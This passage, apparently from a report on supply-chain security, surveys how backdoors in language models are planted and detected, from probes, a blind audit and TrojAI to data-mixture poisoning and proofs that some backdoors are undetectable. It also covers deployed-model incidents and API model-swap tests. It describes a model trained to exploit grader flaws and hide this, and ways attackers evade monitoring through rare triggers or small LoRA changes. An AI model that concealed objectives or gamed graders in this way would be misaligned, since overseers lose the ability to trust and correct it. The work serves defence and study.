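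A test can detect a trigger without finding the part of the model that carries out the harmful behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made two small models switch from English to French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, similarly notes that a safety filter has to flag danger but doesn't have to explain the mechanism behind it. Hughes and colleagues are less optimistic about using directions already known to represent a harmful behaviour, because they found that a backdoor's effect inside a model often did not resemble the usual internal representation of the same behaviour.

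These methods are hard to use when deciding whether to download a model, because a probe classifies prompts and has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an examiner has prompts containing the trigger. A company that runs the model could instead leave the probe on during normal use, which might expose the backdoor the first time the attacker activates it.

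A probe might produce many false alarms, because triggered prompts would be rare and even a probe with an AUROC above 99% could wrongly flag 1% of prompts without the trigger.

### Blind audits and the TrojAI programme

In all these studies, the researchers knew what they had planted. A blind audit is a harder test because the people examining the model don't know what is wrong with it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that developers use to train models, and to conceal this. Four teams then had three days to find the hidden objective. The three teams that had both the weights and the training data succeeded, using unusual prompts, searches of the data and tools for analysing the model's internal activity. The fourth team failed, having only been able to send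 the model prompts and read its answers.

The audit suggests that access matters a great deal, although the one unsuccessful team may have failed because of bad luck rather than lack of access. The task was easier in one respect than finding a typical backdoor, because the hidden objective affected the model's behaviour in many ordinary conversations, whereas a backdoor may do nothing until its trigger appears. The teams also knew that there was something to find, unlike someone choosing a model on Hugging Face.

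TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, tested automatic detectors in competitive rounds from 2020. Teams had to decide whether a finished model contained a backdoor, because organisations often use models whose training they can't inspect. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

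Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the examiner had a set of reference models. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the overall statistics was too small to notice. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that activates the backdoor. It needed much more computing time but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models in the competition grew.

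Detectors that worked for image recognition often failed on language, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. The teams also encountered weaknesses that nobody had planted, which the programme calls natural trojans. For example, an image model may learn to associate cows with grass because its training pictures usually showed them together. Someone can exploit such a weakness much like a backdoor, so finding an input that makes a model misbehave doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it. In the software cases, malicious code was itself strong evidence of an attack, but identifying a compromised model may require evidence of how the weakness got there.

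Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks after the date on this report, avoids the first problem because it doesn't search all possible inputs. However, Microsoft tested it on fixed phrases rather than abstract triggers.

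The programme also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model. Its methods could reduce the threat, but nobody could be sure that the resulting model was clean. The safest response to a backdoored model may therefore be to replace it with a clean version, if one exists.

### What a check of the training data can miss

A developer that trains its own model can also inspect the training data, which people who download the model usually can't. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data can look harmless to a reader and in a trial run, yet create a backdoor once a developer combines it with clean data.

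In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 results contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from unrelated data if the same base model produced it. But a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never in response to control prompts.

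Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. Suppose that training sets two numbers: *a*, how strongly the number task leads to German, and *b*, how strongly the name Michael does. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the data only require that

*a* + *b* = 1.

Many combinations of *a*, the task's effect, and *b*, the name's effect, satisfy this, and training tends to assign most of the effect to the task. If someone later asks for a short story and mentions Michael, only *b* matters, and it is small, so the model answers in English. The clean examples contain the task without the name and show no shift toward German, so fitting them forces *a* = 0, which leaves *b* = 1 and makes the name the trigger.

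Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra training that came with the clean data does not explain the result. Similar effects appeared in other settings. In one, the poisoned data paired answers that cheated on a grading test with an instruction to care only about passing. Training on this data alone left the rate of harmful answers under that instruction at 6.7%, about the same as before. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 15.7% but did not change it under an ordinary instruction, which a tester would be more likely to use.

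This is a problem for developers who check data in batches. A company that buys data from three suppliers might train a small test model on each batch, find nothing wrong, and combine all three. To rule out the effect, it would have to test the final mixture with the right trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that, in small models, the effect was strongest when the clean data was similar to the poisoned data. No one knows how often such a combination would occur in the much more varied data of a large commercial model.

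The methods discussed so far require different kinds of access:

| Method | Weights | Clean reference model | Training data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No | No | A way to score the suspected harm |
| Token ranking in ToxScreen | Only the ability to run the model | No | No | Knowledge of the suspected harm; about 3.6 million test prompts |
| Anthropic's probe | Yes | No | No | Someone has to enter the trigger |
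| Feature detector of Mahmoud and colleagues | Yes | Yes, to find the features | No | One known backdoor to learn from; someone has to enter the trigger |
| Weight analysis in TrojAI | Yes | Yes, preferably several | No | Works best on small models |
| Trigger inversion in TrojAI | Yes | Not necessarily | No | A lot of computing time |
| The 2025 blind audit | Yes, for the teams that succeeded | No | Yes, for the teams that succeeded | Skilled people and up to three days |
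| Trial training on suspect data | No | A clean model to train | Yes, the complete mixture | The trigger, to test the result |

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tools might overcome some of these limits, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical test can find certain backdoors. "Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Imagine that an examiner receives either a clean model or a backdoored one and runs a test *T* that answers "backdoored" or "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that finishes in a reasonable time, the difference

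| P(*T* answers "backdoored" for the backdoored model) − P(*T* answers "backdoored" for the clean model) |

is so close to zero that it makes no practical difference. In other words, the test is almost no better than guessing. An examiner with unlimited computing time might still succeed, just as someone with unlimited time could guess a secret key.

The first of the two main results the paper proves applies when the examiner can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. An attacker can add a backdoor that this examiner can't detect to any model of the type studied, which learns to sort inputs into categories. The backdoor activates only when the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the attacker can produce. Testing more inputs doesn't help, because finding one that activates the backdoor would amount to forging a signature.

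This proof depends on the standard assumption that nobody can forge such signatures in a reasonable time. It also doesn't cover an examiner who has the weights and might recognise the part of the model that checks the signature.

The second result covers an examiner who has both the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models. These are trained by methods that start with a large set of random numbers, leave them fixed, and train only a simple final step. An attacker can choose numbers that look random but conceal a backdoor. The examiner cannot distinguish them from truly random ones, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The attacker can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

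The second proof does not apply to today's language models, because developers train the weights throughout the model instead of leaving most of them at random starting values. Neither proof implies that every backdoor is undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors it was tested on, and an attacker would have to use a special construction to get the protection the theorem describes. But the theorem does imply that no test that only queries a model can certify that it has no backdoor of any kind, however many prompts the test uses.

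Kaneko (2026) offers a partial reply in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, which considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of the training examples, meaning the responses those examples teach. The model has to learn a rule for recognising triggers from these examples. If the model can learn the rule, an examiner with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. Training will fail if the rule is as hard to learn as breaking a cipher, so there will be no working backdoor.

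Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. The attacker's and the examiner's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, but neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The reply does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that does this, and Lazarus, which needs no retraining, also seems to fall outside his proof. Anyone who uploads a model can use such methods because they control the model file. The methods would be much harder for someone who can only slip poisoned documents into a developer's training data.

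Kaneko's examiner needs both the weights and examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. He notes that in practice these examples come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from investigations after an incident. In the second case, somebody has already noticed the harm.

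## Changed behaviour in deployed models: how soon people noticed

No attack through a model's weights is publicly known, so the closest evidence of how soon one would be noticed comes from models whose behaviour changed in ways the companies running them had not intended or approved. Some of these companies have published dates. Most of the changes were accidents, but xAI blamed two on employees acting without permission, which is closer to tampering. None involved a trigger designed to stay hidden, so a carefully made backdoor would probably go unnoticed for longer than these changes did.

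The companies rarely say when they identified a cause, so the intervals below run from the start of a change to its fix.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

The first began on 5 August 2025, when 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how engineers spread work between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Misrouted requests got worse answers, but nothing in the answers showed why. A user who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it for follow-up messages, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this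 period had at least one message misrouted.

The second fault was easier to see. From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third began on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) with a change to the code that picks each token. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software keeps only the more likely ones before choosing among them at random. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, but it sometimes dropped the single most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the error until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could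 work on one request and fail on the next. The fault also came and went depending on whether debugging tools were running, which was an accident, whereas the xz backdoor avoided such tools on purpose.

| Fault and model | Start | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted text, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 August | 28 August | 3 |
| Corrupted text, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
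| Dropped tokens, Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Dropped tokens, Opus 3 (suspected) | 25 or 26 August | 12 September | 17 or 18 |

In an earlier notice, mentioned in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), Anthropic put the length of the Opus 4 and 4.1 problem at 56.5 hours. The routing fix reached customers on Amazon's cloud on 18 September, 44 days after the fault began, but at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there had been misrouted.

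*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults went undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. This is accurate but easy to misread, because the routing fault affected only about 0.8% of requests for the first 24 of the 30 days and a much larger share only in the last six.

### Why evaluations missed the faults

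Anthropic tested its models with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and tried changes on a small group of servers or users first. These checks did not detect the degradation that users were reporting.

A benchmark might not have revealed the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, and chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.8 percentage points from one run to the next. If 0.8% of the questions, or four, go to a bad server, getting all four wrong would lower the score by at most 0.8 points. If 16% of the questions, or 80, go there and accuracy on those falls from 80% to 70%, the overall score drops by 1.6 points, which is still within the typical variation from chance.

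Anthropic gave further reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that checks only the final answer may show no loss of quality. The company also did not continuously run its quality evaluations on the servers its customers used, and tests run elsewhere would not pass through the faulty routing.

Users, however, began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only when they became more frequent and persistent in late August. Some of the first complaints may have been unrelated to the fault. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's server change, because the change was routine. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. As in the SolarWinds case, people had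 noticed real effects, but the reports did not point to a single cause.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by making it harder for engineers to look up the bad answers. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its controls limit engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. In its public incident log, *Model output quality*, Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports" that helped it isolate the faults. It has since added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment, made its evaluations more sensitive and decided to run them continuously on production systems.

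### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later Anthropic had to explain another decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the models:

- From 4 March to 7 April 2026 (34 days), Claude Code by default had the model think less before answering. Anthropic made this change deliberately and told users about it, but misjudged how they would feel about the loss of quality.
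- From 26 March to 10 April (15 days), a bug deleted the model's record of its earlier reasoning. Engineers had meant to clear the record once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but the software went on clearing it at every turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- From 16 to 20 April (4 days), a new instruction told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and the text between its actions to 25. Combined with other changes to the instructions, this made its code worse.

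The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic had tested the length limits for weeks without finding a problem. It ran broader evaluations only after users complained, removing lines from the instructions to measure their effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic again credited users, particularly those who posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

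On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 actions by Claude Code, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). She attributed the change in behaviour to updates made in February, but the earliest change in Anthropic's postmortem dates from 4 March. Her data may have captured some ordinary variation, or there may have been another cause that Anthropic did not identify. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses before the postmortem. An operator that regularly receives many unfounded complaints can easily dismiss the valid ones.

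Automated code review might have helped. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models. Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had the related code for context, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Unauthorised instructions in Grok

On 14 May 2025, people on the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok about topics such as baseball statistics and got answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat quotes xAI as saying that at about 3:15 AM PST that day, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt on X, the standing instructions that an operator puts ahead of every conversation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

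404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that Grok's strange answers continued for a few hours. xAI published its explanation late the next day, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The change lasted hours, but its exact duration is unknown because xAI did not say when it had reversed it.

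People could tell something was wrong when Grok answered a question about baseball by bringing up South African politics, even if they didn't know how it normally behaved. Grok's answers were also public posts, so people could quickly see that others were having the same problem. Claude's users were in private conversations, and each had to decide whether a poor answer was bad luck.

An earlier change, in February 2025, was less conspicuous. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok briefly censored sources that said Elon Musk and Donald Trump were spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. The change affected only answers on that subject, and an answer with a source missing can look normal. People still noticed it soon enough for Engadget to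 call the episode brief, though xAI's explanation, as reported there, gives no start or end time.

IT-Online reported that after the May incident xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so the public could review each change. The company also planned a team to watch around the clock for bad answers its automated systems missed. Unlike Codecov's customers, who could compare checksums, Grok's users have no direct way to check that xAI's servers use the published prompts.

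### Testing whether two models are the same

Outsiders can test a deployed model before anyone notices a strange answer. Many companies offer the same publicly released models through an API, a service that lets programs send prompts and receive answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether such a service runs the model it advertises. The auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model's weights, using the same prompts and settings, and tests whether both sets could have come from one source.

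Since a model chooses tokens partly at random, its answers vary even when nothing has changed. The test therefore compares the variation within each set with the differences between the sets. Let *p* and *p*′ be two answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt, and *q* and *q*′ two answers from the service. The function *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and E stands for an average over many pairs. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

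MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)].

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match in 14, and an answer from the copy matches one from the service in 10. The statistic is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the service ran the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and the statistic would be close to zero. To measure how much the statistic varies from zero by chance, the auditor compares the trusted copy with itself many times, then sets the alarm threshold at a level that only 5% of those comparisons exceed.

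The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, or 250 per source. The test's median power was 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical difference about three times in four. The differences included watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, and quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. The test could also detect further training. After Gao and colleagues trained a model on computer code for only 42 steps, the test detected the change in its Wikipedia continuations more than half the time.

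"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024, each a particular model at a particular provider, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The differences don't show that anyone had compromised the endpoints, because providers also quantize models to cut costs and can make mistakes in their software. Co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says Together received no results before publication.

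Other researchers had less success with the method. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the method's statistical power stayed below 20% when the provider had quantized a smaller model. Running the same weights on different software could also produce large differences, even at a reputable provider, so the test could wrongly flag an honest provider.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

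Answers are inefficient evidence because each token shows only which option the model picked. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely each of several options was. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x", requests one token, and checks whether the average log probabilities have shifted since an earlier sample. The test could detect a single step of ordinary further training. Running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

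The team monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. Two providers said they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply. The method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned them.

The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues removes this requirement by using prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. The method's sensitivity comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and a slight change to the weights raises one score by 0.01. That token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. To find suitable prompts, the auditor sends many short ones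 three times each and keeps those that don't get the same answer every time.

This method found eight lasting changes in 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one.

A provider can also swap the model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. It also cites research in which a weaker model learned to imitate a better one's answers to identification tests. Outright substitution is common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the full official price for GPT-5, but whose answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

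*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect dilution by counting answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to give. When 10% of answers came from another model, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints was at most 6.9%. Earlier tests, adjusted to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings, had no power with 200 requests. That adjustment is necessary because a different system prompt can shift a model's answers considerably even when the model is unchanged, as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out. *AgentProv* (2026) compares a model's choice of tools instead of its text.

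### Broad changes and rare triggers

A small share of altered answers is hard to detect partly because the MMD is a squared distance. If a fraction *ε* of a service's answers comes from altered behaviour and the rest from the original model, the MMD is *ε*² times what it would be if every answer were altered. When 10% of answers are altered, it is a hundredth of that value.

The table applies this to an auditor who sends 250 different requests.

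| Share of requests affected | Expected number among 250 | Chance of at least one | MMD relative to a complete change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250 | 100% | 1 |
| 16% (Sonnet 4, worst hour) | 40 | Almost 100% | 1/39 |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4, early August) | 2 | 87% | 1/15,625 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 1/100,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.025% | 1/1,000,000,000,000 |

In early August 2025, an auditor would probably have received one or two misrouted answers from Sonnet 4, but these would hardly have changed the statistic. If a trigger occurs in one request in 10,000, the auditor would most likely never see an altered answer. Gao and colleagues' design makes seeing one even less likely because it repeats 25 prompts about ten times each. Repeating a prompt can catch random misrouting, but it can't reveal a trigger that the prompt doesn't contain. The 25 prompts therefore have only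 about a 0.25% chance of including the trigger. An attacker can also choose a trigger phrase that no ordinary user would type.

An auditor who hasn't found a backdoor's trigger may still be able to detect that someone changed the weights. The experiments with further training suggest that training a model on one subject slightly alters its answers on others, and the log probability test is sensitive enough to pick up very small shifts. If an attacker replaced a monitored, clean model with a backdoored one, the monitoring might raise an alarm within hours. The auditor would then have to work out whether the change was malicious. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year and usually got no explanation, so one more would look like a routine update. An attacker could also use LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of adjusting all the weights. In one small model,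 a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step, and all the methods tested had trouble detecting such changes.

A backdoor in the chat template, like the one Fogel and colleagues built, may leave no trace of this kind. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before and calculates the same probabilities, so tests that don't include the trigger can't find a difference.

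A verifier who checks real conversations doesn't have to guess the trigger. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and verifier use the same random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. The verifier reruns a recorded conversation on a trusted copy of the model, and over 98% of the tokens should match. The method detected weights rounded to four bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. If an attacker had activated a backdoor in a recorded conversation, the answer should differ from the trusted copy's. This works only if the verifier checks that conversation and the trusted copy is clean. If the developer had released the model with the backdoor already in it, the tokens would match, just as checksums would.

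## What the cases share, and how long a compromised model could last

In every case below where the finder is known, the finder did not work for the publisher of the compromised software or model. Times are in UTC.

| Case | Release | First anomaly | Identification | Removal | Dwell time | What exposed it | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream | 5 October 2018 | 29 October | 20 November | 26 November | 46 days | Deprecation warning | Users of another tool |
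| SolarWinds | Late March 2020 | Late May | By 12 December | Date unclear | About 260 days | Account alert | FireEye, a customer |
| Codecov | 31 January 2021 | 1 April | 1 April | 1 April | 60 days | Checksum mismatch | A customer |
| xz utils | 24 February 2024 | About 27 February | 28 March | 28 March (Debian) | 33 days | Memory errors and processor use | Freund, a user |
| LiteLLM, March | 24 March 2026, 10:39 | 11:09 | 11:40 | 13:11 | 61 minutes | Frozen laptop | McMahon, a user |
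| axios | 31 March 2026, 00:21 | About 01:00 | About 01:00 | 03:15 | About 40 minutes | Probably automated scanning | Security companies |
| LiteLLM, October | 21 October 2026, about 11:40 | Unknown | Before 13:00 | 13:23 | Under 80 minutes | Unknown | Unknown |
| timdedid's models | 21 and 22 November 2026 | 26 November | 26 or 27 November | By 28 November | 4 to 6 days | Scan of the whole site | Düzgün |
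| Mir2k's models | 22 and 24 November 2026 | 26 November | 26 or 27 November | By 28 November | 2 to 5 days | Scan of the whole site | Düzgün |

Some of these dates are uncertain. SolarWinds says that no customer received the malicious update before late March 2020, but Zetter's *Research Uncovers New Command Servers Used in SolarWinds Campaign* discusses two servers that may have been sending malware to victims in February. The attackers might have had another way into those networks, or used an earlier malicious version of Orion that nobody has found. An earlier version would raise the dwell time to about 300 days. The first community report about axios came at around 02:00, according to rfxn, a site about Linux malware. That is too late, because a maintainer had already contacted npm at 01:38. The attackers deleted the earliest reports, which may explain the difference.

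Users were better placed than publishers to detect compromises because there were many of them, working in different conditions. Seric was trying out a new version of Node.js, Freund had reduced background activity on his machine to an unusual degree, and McMahon's editor downloaded the compromised version of LiteLLM six minutes after it was uploaded. A publisher that tests its product on a few standard machines is unlikely to reproduce such conditions.

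Investigators found the cause quickly when the symptom also pointed to a file. The stack trace in the event-stream case showed flatmap-stream, Codecov's mismatch involved a single script, and McMahon could search his disk for the text of a strange command. SUNBURST's traffic pointed only to a server, and investigators took another 200 days to find the file. A strange answer from a language model is even harder to trace, because billions of weights produce it together.

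Symptoms can also mislead. On the day xz 5.6.0 came out, users of the Gentoo distribution began seeing crashes. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* attributes these to an ordinary bug in a feature that the backdoor also relied on. Gentoo's sshd did not load the compromised library, so anyone who traced the crashes would have fixed that bug without discovering the attack.

The cases differ most in how many machines showed a symptom. The event-stream payload targeted one wallet, and SUNBURST did little on most networks, but every installation of the malicious axios versions contacted a server that Microsoft (2026) linked to an attack group it calls Sapphire Sleet. The newer payloads also spread faster. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports 46,996 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in 46 minutes, or about 1,000 a minute, though PyPI's records show that the versions were available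 for much longer than that. Willison also reports that 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM and that 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

### How much was luck

Three of these discoveries were accidents. Seric, Freund and McMahon were each doing something else when they noticed a symptom.

The other discoveries with a known or probable cause came from deliberate checks. Codecov's customer compared checksums to see whether the script had changed. FireEye's login system sent alerts about newly registered phones because attackers register phones of their own, and the company had a procedure for following up on those alerts. Düzgün scanned Hugging Face for malicious models, and security companies scan npm for malicious packages.

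Luck still affected how long some of these checks took. FireEye had designed its alert to detect stolen accounts. The alert led to a tampered update only because the attackers had started using stolen accounts and an analyst did not dismiss it. Codecov's check was designed for the kind of tampering that occurred, but so few customers used it that 60 days passed before one reported a mismatch.

Even the accidents were less improbable than they seem. Suppose 20,000 developers use a compromised package, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering the problem in a given month. It would be remarkable for any particular developer to find it, but the chance that at least one does is

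1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

This reasoning depends on each user having some chance of seeing a symptom. If a payload produces no symptom on ordinary machines, adding users doesn't make detection more likely, and only a deliberate check can find the payload.

### What the known cases leave out

A table of discovered compromises can't include any that are still hidden, so typical dwell times look shorter than they are. Suppose attackers release two malicious packages every month. One is always found after a month and the other after five years. Someone who collects the known cases after two years will have only those found within a month and calculate an average dwell time of one month. The true average is 30.5 months.

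The bias is strongest for recent attacks. In early December 2026, a compromise that began that year could have a recorded dwell time of at most about 11 months. Some of the apparent improvement since 2018 may therefore disappear as people discover older attacks.

In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, Schneier (2024) argues that xz was probably not the only attempt to insert a backdoor into critical software. Because its discovery was so lucky, he infers that other attempts have probably succeeded. If each attack has a probability *d* of being discovered, there are on average (1 − *d*)/*d* undiscovered attacks for each discovered one. That ratio is nine if *d* is 10% and 0.25 if *d* is 80%. But we can't estimate *d* well from a single case. Freund was lucky to find the backdoor in its fifth week, but if he had missed it, someone else might have found it months later.

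Well-known cases introduce another bias because they tend to involve popular software, which has many users who could notice a problem. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined a broader sample of 174 malicious packages that attackers published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems between 2015 and 2019. The packages were available for an average of 209 days before they were publicly reported. The median was 67 days and the maximum was 1,216, so a minority of very long cases raised the average. Attackers had disguised most of the packages with names resembling those of popular ones.

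Ohm and colleagues could obtain the code of only 174 of the 469 malicious packages they identified. Of those 174, 157 belonged to 21 groups with shared code or dependencies, so the sample contains far fewer than 174 independent attacks. In one group, a PyPI package called jeilyfish led to the theft of login keys from Windows machines and stayed up for a year. It was reported 13 days after the attacker published a second package that depended on it.

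Later cases vary just as much:

| Package or group | Period | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| img-to-native and native-runner, npm | 26 to 28 September 2026 | 2 days |
| indexed-btree, npm | 18 June to 22 September 2026 at the latest | Up to 96 days |
| function-flag, npm | July 2024 to October 2026, still available when reported | More than 2 years |
| A package that stole Amazon cloud credentials, PyPI | March 2021 to November 2024 | About 3 years 8 months |

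*CHASE* (2026) includes the 2021 case and gives a total of 37,100 downloads. The package indexed-btree imitated a genuine data-sorting package. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) explains that its payload ran when a program used the package, not when someone installed it, and then deleted its own traces. The attackers seem to have adapted to a recent change in npm, which had stopped packages from running scripts automatically at installation.

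The same operator published function-flag, img-to-native and native-runner. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) describes the campaign, called MALFEX, and one way function-flag hid its payload. In the latest version, the installation script makes the package draw text in a font called "Bloody", and the font's name activates a hidden routine that downloads and runs a program. The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) reports that the campaign began on 6 August 2023, and that when npm removed native-runner and img-to-native after two days, the operator published replacements within two more days.

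One attacker's packages on one registry lasted from two days to more than two years. Popularity probably explains much of the contrast with LiteLLM. The package function-flag was downloaded 37,419 times in over two years, while LiteLLM's malicious versions reached that number in about 48 minutes, by PyPI's count.

Accidental security flaws take even longer to come to light. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first vulnerable release of an npm package and the publication of the flaw. In one way, an accidental flaw is a better comparison for a backdoored model than password-stealing code is, because it does nothing visible until someone exploits it. The comparison is inexact because nobody hides an accidental flaw on purpose, and many of the flaws in the study were in code that few people had reason to examine.

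### How common malicious uploads are

Systematic scans avoid some of this selection because they examine everything uploaded in a given period. *MalGuard* (2025) scanned 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks and confirmed 113 as malicious, or about one in 570. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) analysed 91,949 packages in 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, or about one in 1,000 packages. Both figures are minimums because scanners miss malicious packages they can't recognise.

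Düzgün found five malicious repositories among 3.27 million on Hugging Face, or one in about 650,000. The PyPI studies found rates hundreds of times higher, but they counted new uploads, while Düzgün counted what was left on the site after earlier removals and looked mainly for signs of tampering in GGUF files. The gap therefore doesn't show that models are that much safer than packages.

Copies also remain after a package is removed. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, sites that copy PyPI's contents for other users. A malicious model can survive the same way, as timdedid's did on Ollama.

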